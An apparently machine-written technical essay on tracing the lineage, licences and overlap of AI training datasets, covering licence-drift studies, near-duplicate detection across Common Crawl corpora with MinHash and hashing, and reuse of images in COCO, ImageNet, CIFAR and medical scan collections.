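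The scores determine a dataset's class, from A-1 to C-2. Class A is suitable for commercial use, class B is suitable for internal research, and class C is unsuitable for any use, including training. UltraFeedback, a text dataset with the permissive MIT licence, is in class A-3 when assessed on its own. Its graph includes the datasets UltraChat, ShareGPT and Evol-Instruct, the model GPT-4 and, further back, Common Crawl. GPT-4 and Common Crawl move it to class C-2.

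The agent put 2,852 datasets in class A on their own terms, but only 605 of them, or 21 per cent, were still fit for commercial use once it took their ancestry into account. The other 2,247 had something in their history that a reader of the licence would not have guessed. The agent gives Common Crawl and GPT-4 the lowest class, and anything descended from either gets that class too, however little it took, so the figure doesn't represent 2,247 separate legal problems.

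Disagreements were also common between neighbours in the graph. Kim and colleagues examined 25,266 direct links between an item and something its makers had used, and in 16,314 of them, or about 65 per cent, the newer item was in a safer class than its source. (The paper has 62.6 per cent, which doesn't match its own counts.)

The graphs were often short. Of the 3,612 starting datasets, 1,526 had no recorded dependencies. Some of those may be original, but the researchers acknowledge that datasets with no information about their construction are "not rare". Among the others, the median depth was two steps and the maximum was sixteen.

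To test the agent, Kim and colleagues picked 216 datasets at random from the 1,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. Five trained legal experts searched for the sources of each one and agreed on an answer key. Five lawyers, who split the datasets between them, then did the same task for comparison. The score was the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sources on both the answer key and the lawyer's or agent's list by the number on either:

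$$J=\frac{|\text{found}\cap\text{true}|}{|\text{found}\cup\text{true}|}$$

The lawyers scored 64.19 per cent and the agent 81.04 per cent. Subtracting these scores from 100 gives the paper's conclusion that the experts overlooked more than 35 per cent of the dependencies and the agent fewer than 19 per cent. But wrong additions also lower the score. If a dataset has ten true sources and a lawyer lists eight of them plus two false ones, the score is 8/12, or 67 per cent, which implies that a third were missed when only a fifth were. The two percentages are therefore upper limits on the share missed, and *tracing recall*, the fraction of true lineage links that a method finds, was at least 64 per cent for the lawyers and 81 per cent for the agent.

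Those figures apply only to documented links. The experts made the answer key by reading public pages, so a source that a dataset's makers never mentioned would be missing from the key, and failing to find it wouldn't lower anyone's score. Recall measured against all true links, including hidden reuse, must be lower, but we can't determine how much lower from this test.

Missed links also compound over several steps. If a method finds each link 81 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will trace a three-step chain back to an ancestor only 53 per cent of the time. At 64 per cent per link, it would succeed about 26 per cent of the time. A second route to the same ancestor would improve the odds, but each missing link can only make two datasets look more separate than they are.

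The agent took 53 seconds and cost 29 cents per dataset, compared with 40 minutes and $207 for a lawyer. General-purpose assistants did much worse at finding sources. ChatGPT-4o scored 25 per cent and Perplexity Pro 28 per cent, but these were September 2024 versions, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

### Licence loss along supply chains

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada traced licences from datasets to the models trained on them, and then to the applications that use those models. They started with records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, and looked for contradictions between the licences of linked items, such as a model that allows commercial use when its training dataset forbids it. They found these contradictions, known as *licence drift*, in 17.5 per cent of the links from datasets to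 models and 35.5 per cent of the links from models to applications.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as a contradiction. Jewitt and colleagues found conflicts in 35.5 per cent of the links between models and applications using their own compatibility table, but in 1.1 per cent using a table from an earlier study and 3.2 per cent using the European Union's. The main reason is that their table covers special licences for AI models, which often ban particular uses and require applications to pass on the ban. Almost 85 per cent of the conflicts at this stage involved an application that replaced such a licence with a permissive one.

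*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports licence conflicts in 52 per cent of supply chains for software built on language models. That figure is not comparable either, because it includes missing licences and mismatches between MIT and Apache-2.0, two permissive licences that the Queen's group treats as equivalent. The paper's count of missing licences is more useful for tracing, and shows that 35.4 per cent of the programs, models and datasets had none.

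When a dataset or model has no licence, somebody further down the chain usually gives its descendants one. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, call this *licence laundering*, and use the same term when one kind of licence replaces another. They followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3 per cent of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. When the dataset had none, the model still had one 88.8 per cent of the time.

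For example, 1,656 applications in the study use the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has an Apache-2.0 licence. Its publishers list 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms, but none of this is apparent from the model's own licence. Books3 is a more serious case. It contained 196,640 books from a pirate library but circulated with an MIT label until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. Any author might choose that label for their own work, so it gave no clue to where the books came from.

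The top tenth of datasets with no declared licence account for 89.5 per cent of laundering cases, in which a model acquired a licence that the dataset didn't declare. Better records for a small number of widely used datasets would therefore fix most of the affected links. The Queen's group uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled photographs, as its main example, but it is an imperfect one. According to Stalnaker and colleagues, ImageNet-1K's licence field on Hugging Face is set to "other", which publishers use both for custom terms and for terms they can't identify. The Queen's group counts "other" as no licence and acknowledges that this may overstate the problem.

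In the same 2025 study, among chains with a licence at every stage, a permissive dataset led to a permissive application 95.1 per cent of the time, while every category with stronger conditions was kept less than 7 per cent of the time. The 95.1 per cent figure is weak evidence that developers carried the dataset's licence forward, because about nine in ten of the application licences were permissive anyway. Most would have matched a permissive dataset even if their developers had never looked at it, so two matching MIT labels are very weak evidence that one item came from the other.

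A licence's full text would be better evidence of a dataset's sources than the licence label. Permissive licences generally require anyone who passes the work on to keep the copyright notice, which names the owner. If everyone complied, each copy would name the people whose work went into it. But Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 96.5 per cent of 1,015 datasets with permissive labels lacked the full licence text. Only 2.3 per cent, or about 23 datasets, had both the text and a copyright notice.

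Even when a dataset had both the licence text and a notice, only 27.59 per cent of the models trained on it kept the notice. That figure could easily have been different, because so few datasets had both. For nearly all the other datasets, the trail had already disappeared. By contrast, 74.2 per cent of the applications on GitHub had both the licence text and a notice of their own. Programmers have long put a licence file in a project's main folder, but the habit hasn't carried over to datasets.

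All these studies cover only the documented part of the supply chain. At the time of the 2026 study, 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face listed their training data, and the researchers don't know whether the publishers of the rest are more or less careful about licences.

### Licence errors and separation claims

When a team traces two datasets back to check for a common ancestor, any link where the licence disappears or changes deserves a closer look. Someone who re-uploads data without its licence may well omit its source too, because both tend to be on the page they didn't copy. If a dataset's recorded history stops at an ancestor with a missing or contradictory licence, the team should assign the rest of its ancestry to the "unknown" root.

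Unusual licensing can help identify an ancestor. Stalnaker and colleagues reviewed 185 of the most popular datasets by hand and found three that list both a Creative Commons share-alike licence and the GNU Free Documentation License. All three consist of text from Wikipedia, which uses the same pair. If a dataset with no stated source lists both licences, Wikipedia is a good first guess to check.

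However, a correct licence doesn't prove that the recorded lineage is complete. Licences govern what people may do with a work, and people can comply with one without listing every ancestor. Someone who copies public domain text needs no permission and may not have to give credit. If five datasets share a licence, a person who merges them can properly put that licence on the result, and the label will be the same whether the dataset card names all five or none.

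In one example, Wang and colleagues traced the two language models used by a program called ML-Mamba to two training datasets, ultrachat_200k and ultrafeedback_binarized, both under the MIT licence. Judging by their names, these are versions of UltraChat and UltraFeedback, and in the NEXUS graph UltraChat is one of UltraFeedback's sources. A team that trained a model on one dataset and its checker on the other could confirm that both licences were in order, see different dataset names in the records, and still have trained both models partly on material from UltraChat.

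## Measuring overlap between corpora drawn from Common Crawl

Much of the research comparing datasets' files is on pretraining corpora (a *corpus* is a large collection of text), because most public ones take their web pages from the same source, Common Crawl. This nonprofit organisation has been crawling the web since 2007 and publishes the result of each crawl as a *snapshot*. There were 100 snapshots when Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) wrote *The FineWeb Datasets*, which also describes how the makers of earlier corpora worked.

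### Direct and indirect descendants of the crawl

Some corpus makers took pages straight from Common Crawl. Others started from a corpus that somebody else had already extracted and filtered.

| Corpus | Where its makers got the web text | Link |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | One snapshot, labelled 2019-18 | Crawl |
| OSCAR | Common Crawl | Crawl |
| The Pile (web part) | One snapshot | Crawl |
| RedPajama | Common Crawl and C4 | Both |
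| SlimPajama | RedPajama | Corpus |
| CulturaX | OSCAR and mC4, the multilingual version of C4 | Corpus |
| RefinedWeb | Common Crawl | Crawl |
| Dolma (web part) | Common Crawl | Crawl |
| FineWeb | 96 snapshots | Crawl |
| FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb-ProX-Doc, GneissWeb | FineWeb | Corpus |
| DCLM | Common Crawl | Crawl |
| Zyda | RefinedWeb, SlimPajama, C4, The Pile and others | Corpus |
| Dolma 3 | 104 snapshots, some of them through DCLM, and FineMath | Both |
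| HPLT 3.0 | Common Crawl and the Internet Archive | Crawl |

According to *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026), Common Crawl text reached language models through corpora drawn from it: T5 through C4, BLOOM through OSCAR, and Falcon through RefinedWeb.

A few links between corpora are hard to classify. *UltraX* (2026) describes Ultra-FineWeb as "built upon FineWeb-style data curation", which could mean that Ultra-FineWeb reuses FineWeb's pages or only its methods.

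Dolma 3, the pretraining data for the Olmo 3 models, has links of both kinds. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the dataset's developers used text that DCLM's developers had extracted from Common Crawl, and extracted text themselves from the snapshots DCLM lacked. The mathematical web pages came from FineMath, which also descends from Common Crawl, and the scientific papers came from RedPajama by way of Proof-Pile-2. Pages from the crawl supply 76.1 per cent of the training tokens and FineMath another 2.6 per cent, so Common Crawl's root share is about 79 per cent. Its root share of FineWeb-Edu is 100 per cent, so if a team trained one model on Dolma 3 and its checker on FineWeb-Edu, the shared-root mass would be about 0.79.

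Treating each snapshot as a separate root source would understate the overlap, because the crawler keeps returning to the same pages. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, found that many addresses recurred across snapshots with no change in content. The FineWeb team removed duplicates from the newest snapshot first and worked back to the oldest. From a 2013 snapshot, they kept only about 31 billion tokens and discarded about 460 billion. The discarded text shrank to 171 billion tokens when they deduplicated it on its own, which implies that more than 80 per cent of the distinct text in the 2013 snapshot also appeared in later ones. A corpus built from old snapshots is therefore likely to share many pages with one built from new snapshots.

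The published FineWeb keeps pages that repeat across Common Crawl snapshots. Its makers removed duplicates only within each snapshot, because models trained on the more thoroughly deduplicated version did worse. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of state-media articles that inherits this policy. When its makers kept only the latest copy from each web address, the English part fell from 79 million articles to 21 million. Anyone measuring overlap with FineWeb has to decide whether to count a repeated page once or several times. The version matters too, since FineWeb has grown from 15 trillion tokens to the more than 18.5 trillion reported in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

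### Exact hashing

The simplest way to find common documents is to compare hashes. A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short number, and changing a single character of the text gives a completely different number. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the hash of every document in both corpora.
2. Discard the text and keep the hashes. C4's text would take more than 800 gigabytes of memory, but 365 million hashes of 16 bytes each take about 6.
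3. Count the hashes that occur in both lists.

False matches are extremely unlikely with hashes of that length, but missed matches are common because the two texts must be identical, including spaces.

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, used this method on ten corpora. The corpora are now old, but the results are still a good test of the method, because several pairs have a known relationship:

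| Pair | Known relationship | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama and C4 | RedPajama includes C4 | 50% of RedPajama's unique documents |
| OpenWebText and The Pile | The Pile includes OpenWebText | 50% of OpenWebText's unique documents |
| mC4 (English part) and C4 | mC4's makers used the same crawl data and more | 0.04% of mC4's documents |
| peS2o and S2ORC | peS2o is a cleaned copy of S2ORC, a collection of scientific papers | None |

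The first result is roughly as expected when one corpus contains another. The last is badly misleading, because the sections of each paper are formatted differently in peS2o, and this alone hid every match.

C4 has 365 million documents and the English part of mC4 has 3.9 billion. If the English part of mC4 contained all of C4, C4 would make up about 9 per cent of it, so exact matching found less than one two-hundredth of the possible overlap. Elazar and colleagues again suspect that formatting caused the low count.

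C4, mC4 and OSCAR have 6.8 million web addresses in common but only 12,854 identical texts. Some of the pages may have changed between crawls, but the corpora's makers also processed pages differently. C4's filter, for example, deletes every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark. Many exact matches are therefore strong evidence that two corpora share text, but corpora with few matches may still share a lot of it.

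### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

The usual measure of similarity for finding near-duplicates is the Jaccard index, which compares the sets of short word sequences, or *shingles*, in two documents. If the documents share 80 shingles and contain 100 distinct shingles in total, their similarity is 80/100, or 0.8.

Computing this for every pair is impossible, since a billion documents form about 500 quadrillion pairs. *MinHash* and *locality-sensitive hashing* avoid most of the work:

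1. Split each document into shingles. Tokpanov, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Zyda*, used sequences of 13 words, after converting the text to lower case and removing punctuation.
2. Apply a hash function to every shingle in the document and keep only the lowest value.
3. Repeat with many different hash functions. The list of lowest values is the document's *signature*.
4. Cut each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ values, or rows.
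5. Treat two documents as a candidate pair if they agree on every row of at least one band. A computer can find these pairs by sorting, without comparing each document with every other.
6. Check the candidates, if there is time, and group the matching documents into clusters.

The method works because two documents with similarity $s$ have the same lowest hash value with probability $s$. A hash function in effect shuffles all the shingles that occur in either document, and the shingle that comes first has the lowest value. If that shingle is in both documents, their lowest value is the same.

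The chance of agreeing on all $r$ rows of a band is therefore $s^r$, and the chance of failing to do so in all $b$ bands is $(1-s^r)^b$. The probability that the pair becomes a candidate is

$$P(s)=1-(1-s^r)^b$$

For Zyda's stricter search, which was meant to find documents at least 80 per cent similar, the developers used 9 bands of 13 rows. At a similarity of 0.8, $0.8^{13}$ is about 0.055, and $1-0.945^9$ is about 0.40. At 0.9, the same calculation gives 0.93. The search therefore misses most of the pairs that only just meet the threshold. Other settings behave quite differently:

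| Similarity | 9 bands of 13 (Zyda, 80% threshold) | 14 bands of 8 (FineWeb) | 32 bands of 4 (Zyda, 40% threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Tokpanov and colleagues give a false-negative rate of 3.3 per cent for the 80 per cent threshold. This matches the area under the curve of missed pairs between 0.8 and 1, which would explain why it looks so low beside the 60 per cent of pairs missed at 0.8. Dividing the area by the interval's width, 0.2, gives the average chance of missing a pair there, about 17 per cent.

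The formula can also reveal a mistake in the documentation. In the RefinedWeb paper, Penedo and colleagues say they used 20 buckets (bands) of 450 hashes, and they describe these settings as more aggressive than those for The Pile. But with 20 bands of 450, even two documents with a similarity of 0.99 would match only about a fifth of the time. The numbers are probably reversed, because 450 bands of 20 would find more than 99 per cent of pairs with a similarity of 0.8.

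Two overlap figures are comparable only if the researchers used similar shingles and bands. Clustering also complicates the comparison, because if document A matches C and C matches B, all three go into one cluster even if A and B are not very similar.

### What Zyda's token counts measure

Zyda's developers merged seven existing datasets, filtered them, and then removed near-duplicates both within and between them. The total fell from 1.96 trillion tokens to 1.53 trillion at the 80 per cent threshold and 1.30 trillion at the 40 per cent threshold. When a cluster contained documents from several datasets, the developers kept one from the dataset they ranked highest. The table lists the datasets in that order, with sizes in billions of tokens:

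| Dataset | Before | After, 80% threshold | After, 40% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 261 | 257 (−1%) | 231 (−11%) |
| RefinedWeb | 580 | 569 (−2%) | 565 (−3%) |
| peS2o | 57 | 56 (−2%) | 53 (−7%) |
| arXiv | 24 | 20 (−20%) | 5 (−81%) |
| C4 | 174 | 157 (−10%) | 118 (−33%) |
| The Pile | 253 | 115 (−54%) | 83 (−67%) |
| SlimPajama | 605 | 355 (−41%) | 242 (−60%) |
| **Total** | **1,955** | **1,530 (−22%)** | **1,297 (−34%)** |

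The ranking, in which RefinedWeb came second and SlimPajama last, explains much of the contrast between them. Suppose two datasets of 100 documents each have 40 in common. If the developers prefer the first, it loses nothing and the second loses 40 per cent. If they prefer the second, the losses are reversed, but the overlap is the same. The losses alone therefore don't show that RefinedWeb has almost nothing in common with the other datasets or that SlimPajama is mostly copied.

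The losses also include text removed for reasons other than overlap. Zyda's quality filter removed 12 per cent of The Pile's documents before the search for duplicates began. The Pile also contains internal duplicates, partly because its makers deliberately included some sources more than once. When the RefinedWeb team deduplicated The Pile on its own, they removed 45 per cent of it. Its loss of 54 per cent in Zyda may therefore be mostly filtering and internal duplicates. Subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give the overlap, because the two teams used different settings and Zyda used a version of The Pile without copyrighted material. SlimPajama's makers had already removed its internal duplicates, so much of its loss probably comes from text it shares with other datasets, such as C4.

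C4 ranked below RefinedWeb, another corpus drawn from Common Crawl, but lost only 10 per cent of its text at the stricter threshold. The filter accounts for about one percentage point of that loss, and the RefinedWeb team had found that about 8 per cent of C4 was internal duplicates, which suggests little overlap between the two corpora. But this may understate the overlap, because the public version of RefinedWeb contains only 600 billion of its 5 trillion tokens, the two corpora's makers extracted text differently, and the stricter search misses many similar pairs. At the 40 per cent threshold, C4 lost a third of its text.

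Most of the arXiv text also disappeared only at the lower threshold. Tokpanov and colleagues sampled the matches and found the same papers in peS2o in a different format. Exact hashing missed this kind of overlap between peS2o and S2ORC.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since measured overlap among newer corpora, mostly in languages other than English. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* pooled public web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. Removing near-duplicates reduced the three collections by 41 to 45 per cent, measured from the token counts after filtering so that filtering doesn't inflate the result. That reduction includes repeats within a corpus as well as overlap between corpora. The share of distinct documents that occur in at least two corpora is a better measure, and it doesn't depend on which copy the researchers keep. This share is 27 per cent for Arabic, 31 per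 cent for Turkish and 33 per cent for Hindi.

The paper treats the corpora's filters as independent, but its largest example doesn't fit that assumption well. C4 and CulturaX share more than 9 billion Arabic tokens of near-duplicate text, some of it because CulturaX's makers took part of their data from mC4.

A corpus from a different crawl gives an idea of how much overlap to expect without Common Crawl. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) used 26 crawls of German academic websites made with separate software between 2012 and 2025. Of the German documents, 88 per cent had no near-duplicate candidate in any of three reference datasets, two of which descend from Common Crawl.

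The remaining 12 per cent give a rough idea of how far separate roots can overlap. Among web pages, 11.3 per cent had a candidate match in the German part of FineWeb2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb, but only 6.2 per cent had a matching address, presumably because some texts appear at several addresses. Idahl and colleagues chose settings that favour finding matches and didn't verify every candidate, so the true overlap could be lower. It could also be higher, because the method misses some pairs.

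Comparing URLs is still a quick first step. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compared two generations of South Slavic web corpora and found that the percentage of shared URLs roughly predicts the percentage of shared texts. This relationship is based on seven pairs of corpora from the same project, so it may not hold for corpora whose makers extracted text differently.

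Avoiding web crawls altogether should reduce the overlap further. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a collection drawn mainly from other sources and reports that it shares less than 2 per cent of pages and 1 per cent of domain names with FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains. The check didn't cover FineWeb's smaller sites.

### Classifiers that distinguish the corpora

Some evidence, however, suggests that corpora from the same crawl are not interchangeable, because a fairly small language model can often identify which one a text came from. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained such a model on text from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, then tested it on 8,192 unseen texts from each. It identified the right corpus 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for random guessing. With only C4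 and FineWeb to choose from, it was right about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for two machine-learning researchers.

To find out what the classifier was using, they changed the texts from C4 and FineWeb and trained it again:

| Change to the texts | Accuracy (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini rewrites them, keeping the format | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini rewrites them with little formatting | 66.0% |
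| Remove line breaks, list markers and similar formatting | 72.4% |
| Keep only the frequency of each word | 63.5% |

A classifier can tell corpora drawn from Common Crawl apart largely by their formatting, which depends on the software that extracted the text. DCLM is especially easy to recognise because its software often puts a blank line between sentences. If two teams processed the same web page with different tools, a classifier could correctly match each version to its corpus even though the content was the same.

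Some of the difference between the corpora comes from real differences in selection. Mansour and Heckel trained a small model on each corpus and measured its *perplexity* on the others, a score that is lower when a model predicts the text better. On DCLM text, the model trained on C4 scored 54.8 and the one trained on DCLM scored 32.3. On FineWeb text, however, the model trained on RefinedWeb did almost as well as the one trained on FineWeb, scoring 35.2 against 34.4. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb also have a similar mix of topics, so a subject that is rare in one may well be rare in all three.

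A classifier can tell two corpora apart with high accuracy even if one contains the other. FineWeb has roughly 20 billion documents, judging by its size and average text length, and C4 has 365 million. If every C4 document were also in FineWeb, word for word, those documents would make up less than 2 per cent of FineWeb. In a test with equal numbers of texts from each corpus, a classifier that answered "C4" whenever a text was in C4, and "FineWeb" otherwise, would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

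Mansour and Heckel acknowledge a related problem with mixtures. If dataset X is 70 per cent news and 30 per cent fiction, and dataset Y is the reverse, a classifier could be right 70 per cent of the time by assigning all news to X and all fiction to Y. This would work even if both datasets drew their news and fiction from the same sources. Classifier accuracy is therefore good evidence that two selections differ, but it can't support a claim that they came from separate sources.

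Fingerprints are more useful for identifying an ancestor. Mansour and Heckel also generated text with three models, each trained on a different corpus (RefinedWeb, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu). A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched the generated text to the right corpus 89 per cent of the time. A team could try this on a model whose developer hasn't disclosed its training data, although the test used three known candidate corpora and base models, which had not been fine-tuned to act as assistants.

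### Leaked credentials as markers of common text

Passwords and access keys that people have accidentally published make good markers of overlap, because many are long random strings. Two people are very unlikely to generate the same one, and it usually survives reformatting that would defeat exact hashing. Truffle Security, a company that searches for leaked credentials, scanned the public datasets on Hugging Face in 2026. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. Of these credentials, 44 per cent were in more than one dataset and 19,380 were in at least ten.

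The clearest example is a pair of re-uploads of Stack-Edu, a collection of computer code. All 19,977 working keys in one were also in the other, which is hard to explain except by copying. Someone pasted another key into a ChatGPT conversation that ended up in the chat collection WildChat, and from there the key spread to 1,131 datasets. Two fine-tuning datasets that contain that key very probably both include material from WildChat, even if their documentation doesn't list it.

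The same key can appear in two datasets even if neither dataset's makers copied from the other. Ayrey found keys from The Stack, a large code collection, in the web part of Dolma 3. A programmer may have published the same key on GitHub and on a web page, and two teams could then have collected it separately. An earlier scan of Common Crawl's December 2024 snapshot found working keys (Truffle Security's *Research finds 12,000 live API keys and passwords in DeepSeek's training data*). Finding a few of those keys in two corpora may only confirm that both descend from the crawl.

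The absence of common keys is weaker evidence. The scan counted only credentials that still worked, so it missed any that their owners had cancelled. Careful publishers also remove credentials before release, and text such as fiction or mathematics problems rarely contains any. For security reasons, Ayrey withholds the keys and most details of where they appeared. A team using this method would have to scan its own two datasets, include cancelled keys, and compare hashes of the results.

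## Finding reused images behind new labels and new names

Text hashing depends on two documents having the same words, but a photograph can keep all of its content while every byte of the file changes, and its labels can change too. Photographs and medical scans are expensive to collect and can serve many purposes, so researchers often reuse them with new labels, a different split between training and test images, or another title.

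### New labels for COCO and ImageNet

COCO is a collection of everyday photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, in which people outlined 80 kinds of object. Many later datasets use the same photographs:

| Dataset | Where its makers got the images | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| COCO 2017 | COCO's 2014 release | A new split into training and validation images |
| COCO-Stuff | COCO | Labels for background such as grass and sky |
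| LVIS | COCO | Outlines for more than 1,000 kinds of object |
| RefCOCO | COCO | Phrases that pick out one object in a picture |
| Visual Genome | Photographs in both COCO and another Flickr collection | Descriptions of objects and how they relate |
| GQA | Visual Genome | Questions and answers based on those descriptions |

Suppose a team trains one model on GQA to answer questions about pictures and another on LVIS to find objects, so that the second can check the first. The two datasets have different names, labels and tasks, but all their photographs come from COCO. LVIS also splits the photographs differently from COCO. Its validation set includes some from COCO's 2017 training set, so a model trained on COCO has already seen some of the pictures used to test it on LVIS.

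ImageNet-1K has about 1.3 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes, and several groups have tried to correct its labels. For the ReaL labels, people re-examined the validation photographs and could give each one several labels. For ReLabel, a model wrote new labels for parts of each training photograph. ImageNetV2 instead keeps the class list and uses newly collected photographs.

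A new labelling pass can correct wrong class names and add objects that the first labellers ignored, but it corrects less if the new labels depend on the old ones. For ReaL, human reviewers judged labels proposed by models that had learned from ImageNet's original labels, so the reviewers could not choose a correct label that none of the models had proposed.

If nearly all the wedding photographs in a dataset come from Europe and North America, correcting the label "wedding" adds no weddings from anywhere else. The images still reflect the same cameras, lighting and habits of people who post on Flickr. Relabelling often keeps the original class list too, and if that list has a single class for mushrooms, even perfect labels won't separate the edible ones from the poisonous ones. In terms of the five meanings of "separate", a relabelled dataset can have a separate labelling process, but it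 still shares its root with the original.

### Four ways to match images

| Method | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Every byte of two files | Copies in another format, or with different compression or metadata |
| Perceptual hash | The coarse pattern of light and dark | Copies that someone rotated, flipped, cropped or padded |
| Embedding search | Features that a neural network has learned to recognise | Copies with changes that the network never learned to ignore |
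| Patient or scene identifier | The recorded identity of the person or place | Anyone with two codes, or none |

File hashes, like exact text hashes, can miss the reuse of an entire dataset. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes a dataset derived entirely from an earlier one, MIMIC-CXR, which has the same X-rays in a hospital file format. Because the formats differ, comparing file hashes would find no matches between the two datasets.

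A *perceptual hash* is a short code that changes little when the picture changes little. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, used one to look for duplicates among 564,885 three-dimensional medical scans:

1. Shrink each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 cells.
2. Find the median brightness of the 4,096 cells.
3. Write 1 for each cell above the median and 0 for the rest.
4. Count the positions where two codes differ, which is their *Hamming distance*. Treat two scans as duplicates if the distance is 100 or less, or about 2.4 per cent of the code.

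They then checked 5,000 pairs by eye. Of the 1,000 pairs the hash had flagged, 989 were duplicates, but so were 974 of the 4,000 it hadn't flagged, many of them different reconstructions of the same scan. We can't calculate overall recall from this sample, because the researchers chose how many pairs to draw from above and below the threshold. But of the 118,487 duplicate pairs they knew of by the end, the standard hash had found 56,051, or 47 per cent. They found the others by adapting the method to particular datasets or tracing the overlaps by hand.

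A looser threshold catches more copies but also more lookalikes, and chest X-rays all look fairly similar. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) describes an audit of tuberculosis datasets that used a 64-bit hash and treated two X-rays as a candidate pair if their hashes were within a distance of 4. No radiologist checked the candidates, so the auditors removed every image involved and didn't call any of them confirmed duplicates. Removing every candidate is sensible when cleaning a test set, but someone who wants to prove reuse has to look at the pairs.

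*Embedding search* uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and looks for images with similar embeddings. Developers often train the network on shifted, flipped or recoloured versions of each image, and it learns to give them similar embeddings. The network will also give similar embeddings to two different photographs of maple leaves, so somebody has to check the results.

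Identifiers can connect images that look nothing alike, such as X-rays of one patient taken years apart. In ChestX-ray14, each filename begins with a patient number. *ReuScope* (2026) compares the official lists of training and test files, which contain 28,008 and 2,797 patients, and finds no patient on both. This is good evidence that the two sets share no patients if the patient numbers are right, which the audit didn't check. Identifiers are much less useful for comparing datasets, because publishers remove names before release and tend to make up their own codes. A patient who visited two hospitals could easily be in two datasets under different codes.

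Finding no matching files is weak evidence that datasets have no patients in common. *LENS-GRF* (2026) reports identical files in different parts of an acne dataset, and warns that files with different hashes may still be crops of one photograph or repeated photographs of one person.

### Near-duplicates in CIFAR

The best-known study of image duplicates concerns CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two benchmarks of small images, each with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Both were drawn from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures from image search engines. They share no images, so their record overlap is zero, but their shared-root mass is 1 when Tiny Images is taken as the root.

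Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, checked how many test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. They trained a small network on the training images and used its embeddings to find the closest training image for each test image. One person then reviewed the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 in a row that were plainly different.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
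|---|---|---|
| Duplicates between test and training set | 286 | 891 |
| Duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Both, as a share of the test set | 3.25% | 10% |
| Error rate of one model (ResNet-110), all test images | 5.3% | 26.1% |
| The same model, test images with a training duplicate | 0% | 2.9% |
| Average rise in error after replacing the duplicates (six models) | 0.41 points | 2.73 points |

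The abstract reports that 3.3 and 10 per cent of test images have duplicates in the training set, but those figures also count duplicates within the test set. Without these, the shares are 2.9 and 8.9 per cent. None of the CIFAR-10 pairs were exact copies, so hashing the files would not have found them.

The count depends on how a duplicate is defined. Barz and Denzler included pairs of different pictures if the difference was visible only at a second glance, and they mention another group that put the figure for CIFAR-10 at 8 per cent. Counts for Tiny Images vary far more. According to *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020), one earlier definition implied that it contained nearly 14 million near-duplicates of the 10,000 test images, or about 1,400 for each. That paper used stricter rules and removed about 24,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 60,000 for CIFAR-100.

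Memorization probably explains most, but perhaps not all, of the rise in error. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the error rate rose by 3.2 points when new pictures replaced the duplicates. Leaving out the 891 test images with training duplicates would have raised it by about 2.3 points, so the new pictures may have been a little harder than average. The ranking of the six models barely changed. In *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which tested models trained on much larger image collections, removing near-duplicates from the test sets made almost no difference to the scores.

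These studies compare training data with test data, but near-duplicates also occur between two training sets. Suppose a team divides CIFAR-100's training images at random and trains a model on each half. If training images have duplicates as often as test images do, about 4 or 5 per cent of each half, or more than 1,000 pictures, would have a near-duplicate in the other half. Both models would then learn from nearly identical versions of those pictures, even though the halves have hardly any files in common.

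### Frankenstein datasets

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, hundreds of teams trained models on whatever chest images they could find. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed 61 of the resulting papers in detail in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. The reasons included data reuse, small samples and weak testing.

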